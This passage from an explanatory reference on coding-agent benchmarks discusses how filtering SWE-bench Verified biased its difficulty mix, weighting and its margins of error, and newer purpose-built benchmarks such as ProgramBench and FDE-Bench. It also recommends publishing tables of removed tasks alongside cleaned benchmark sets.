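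The same scarcity makes the weighted score less certain. OpenHands's 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points either way for the ordinary score, and about the same when the score is weighted to the full test set's mix. Weighting to the training set's mix raises it to 5.6 points, roughly the margin for an ordinary score on only 300 tasks. The 71 multi-file tasks account for more than four fifths of that weighted score's variance.

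A benchmark designed for weighting would include more hard tasks than their share of the work requires, then weight them down. With 250 tasks of each kind and the same solve rates, the margin would fall to about 4.1 points. But SWE-bench could not have supplied 250 multi-file tasks after OpenAI's screen. Only about 17% of the multi-file tasks that OpenAI's reviewers examined ended up in Verified, and at that rate, reviewing all 571 in the full test set would have yielded fewer than 100. Reaching 250 would have required repairing some of the rest.

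Weighting also assumes that the tasks kept in each group resemble the ones removed from it. If reviewers removed the harder multi-file tasks, the 25.4% is too high, and giving it more weight does not fix that. OpenHands scored 29.4% on the full test set, 20 points below the 49.6% that weighting predicts for the same mix of files. Unfair tasks cause part of that gap, and weighting should not reproduce their effect, but the removal of harder tasks from each group probably causes another part.

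Finer groups would make that assumption safer, but they would soon contain too few tasks. Verified has ten tasks with fixes in four or more files, while such tasks make up 18% of the training set. If an agent solved two of the ten, its true solve rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 6% to 51%.

Verified has no tasks with fixes in 7 to 20 files, though 6.5% of the training tasks that Ganhotra could read are of this kind. Weighting can't correct for this because there are no such tasks to weight. The agent's solve rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a score meant to represent the training set's mix has a range of 6.5 points, which more attempts at Verified's tasks would not narrow. The same problem applies to unclear tickets and any other kind of work that the filter removed completely.

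### Writing hard, clear tasks from the start

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro when it published its audit of the benchmark in July 2026. It now hopes experienced software developers will build new benchmarks specifically to test models, because the descriptions, code and tests in old pull requests don't always match. Developers who write all three for a benchmark can make them match.

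Tasks don't need long instructions to be difficult. DeepSWE, a set of 113 feature requests that Cuadron and Gupta list as collected by hand, has specifications of 302 words and fixes of 701 lines. That is less than half a word per changed line, far below SWE-Bench Pro's figure. A short request can therefore call for a large change, though word counts don't show whether the tests are fair.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, makes a task clear by supplying a working example. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, plus the usage documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. If the documentation leaves a detail open, the agent can run the program to find out. In the original study, four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions doing this. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite, so the tasks can be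 very long without being vague.

Some details may still be impossible to find. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a LessWrong forum post, considers a program with a feature missing from its documentation and help text. An agent would have no reason to try the input that triggers it, so any test of that feature would be unfair. The ProgramBench paper mentions this possibility, and the post argues that it happens in the task based on seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences.

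Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 new tasks in the same format, with more checks. Five leading models write tests for each program, in up to 15 separate attempts in total, and a later stage merges tests that check the same behaviour so that one feature can't earn credit many times. Other models inspect each task for faults, repair those they can and submit the task for inspection again. People settle the unclear cases and make the final decisions. Vetto says it aims for "calibrated difficulty" rather than extra difficulty, meaning that partial progress should earn partial credit but copying a program's surface should not earn most of the score. Vetto both built the tasks and published this account of them, so the claim that they are fairer still needs an independent audit.

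*FDE-Bench* offers more direct evidence that its hard tasks are not broken. Its 136 tasks use applications written for the benchmark, with problems modelled on incidents reported on programming forums. The reference solution passes every task, and a second, separately designed solution has passed 132. Seven models each solved between 52.9% and 75.0%. Ten tasks went unsolved by all seven, but the reference solution passes them, so these failures don't suggest that the tasks are impossible. In a small trial on 25 tasks, one engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 92%, compared with 72% for the model alone.

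After the first version, Ding and colleagues revised 29 task specifications (21%) to state how long a service had to remain stable, a requirement the hidden checks already enforced. They also corrected a check that many tasks shared. Writing tasks from scratch doesn't prevent such faults, but it makes them easier to repair because the same people control the text and the tests.

Purpose-built tasks also have a selection bias, because their authors decide what the work looks like. Chu and colleagues argue that experts who write tasks tend to favour adversarial puzzles over normal work. They found a weak correlation (0.20) between models' scores on *TerminalWorld*'s verified subset and on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks experts wrote. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the comparison is weak evidence.

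Automatic grading narrows the choice further. *FDE-Bench* and *ProgramBench Vetted* can only include requirements that a program can check, so they leave out the judgments about design and maintenance that unit tests miss.

### What to publish with a cleaned set

No remedy removes the bias completely, so users need enough information to estimate the remaining bias. The most useful disclosure is a table that breaks down the removed tasks by difficulty and reason for removal, with at least one agent's scores on both the kept and the removed tasks.

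The invented pool of 100 tasks from the start of this reference shows what such a table can do. If the reviewers removed its 40 defective tasks and also rejected ten fair hard ones by mistake, the makers could publish this:

| Difficulty | Collected | Removed for unclear text | Removed for strict tests | Kept | Agent A's solve rate, kept | Agent A's solve rate, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
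| Easy | 50 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 80% | 0% |
| Hard | 50 | 12 | 28 | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| All | 100 | 16 | 34 | 50 | 68% | 4% |

Readers can see that 80% of the easy tasks survived but only 20% of the hard ones. Agent A solved 5% of the removed hard tasks, so some of them were passable, and reviewers should look at those again. If half of the real work is hard, readers can also weight the two solve rates equally to get agent A's success rate on the job in that example, which is 50% rather than the headline 68%.

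Some makers already publish parts of such a table. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists its repairs and removals by fault. *WorkBench Revisited* gives the number of tasks that each type of correction affected, such as 56 with charts that graders had marked wrong because of the end date, and measures how much the corrections changed the scores. It also separates corrections from improvements to the agents' tools. This separation is worth copying because better tools could raise scores even if no task had been unfair. For example, one improvement listed the permitted values in the tool descriptions, so agents no longer had to discover them by trial.

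Publishing the flagged tasks as a separate, labelled set lets other people test the filter. OpenAI released its reviewers' labels for the tasks it left out of SWE-bench Verified, and two years later Aggarwal and Hu used 112 of those tasks to measure how well their models detect strict tests. *Longtail-SWE* releases the original and repaired versions of every task, along with the agents' attempts, so anyone can check whether a repair changed what a task requires.

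A drawback of full publication is that models may train on the released tasks and tests, as they appear to have done with SWE-bench Verified. To limit this, *FDE-Bench* publishes the checks and solutions for only about 30 tasks. For the others, it publishes only what the agent sees, and its maintainers do the grading themselves. Counts and solve rates for removed tasks reveal none of the hidden tests, so a benchmark maker can publish the whole table and still keep the tests private.
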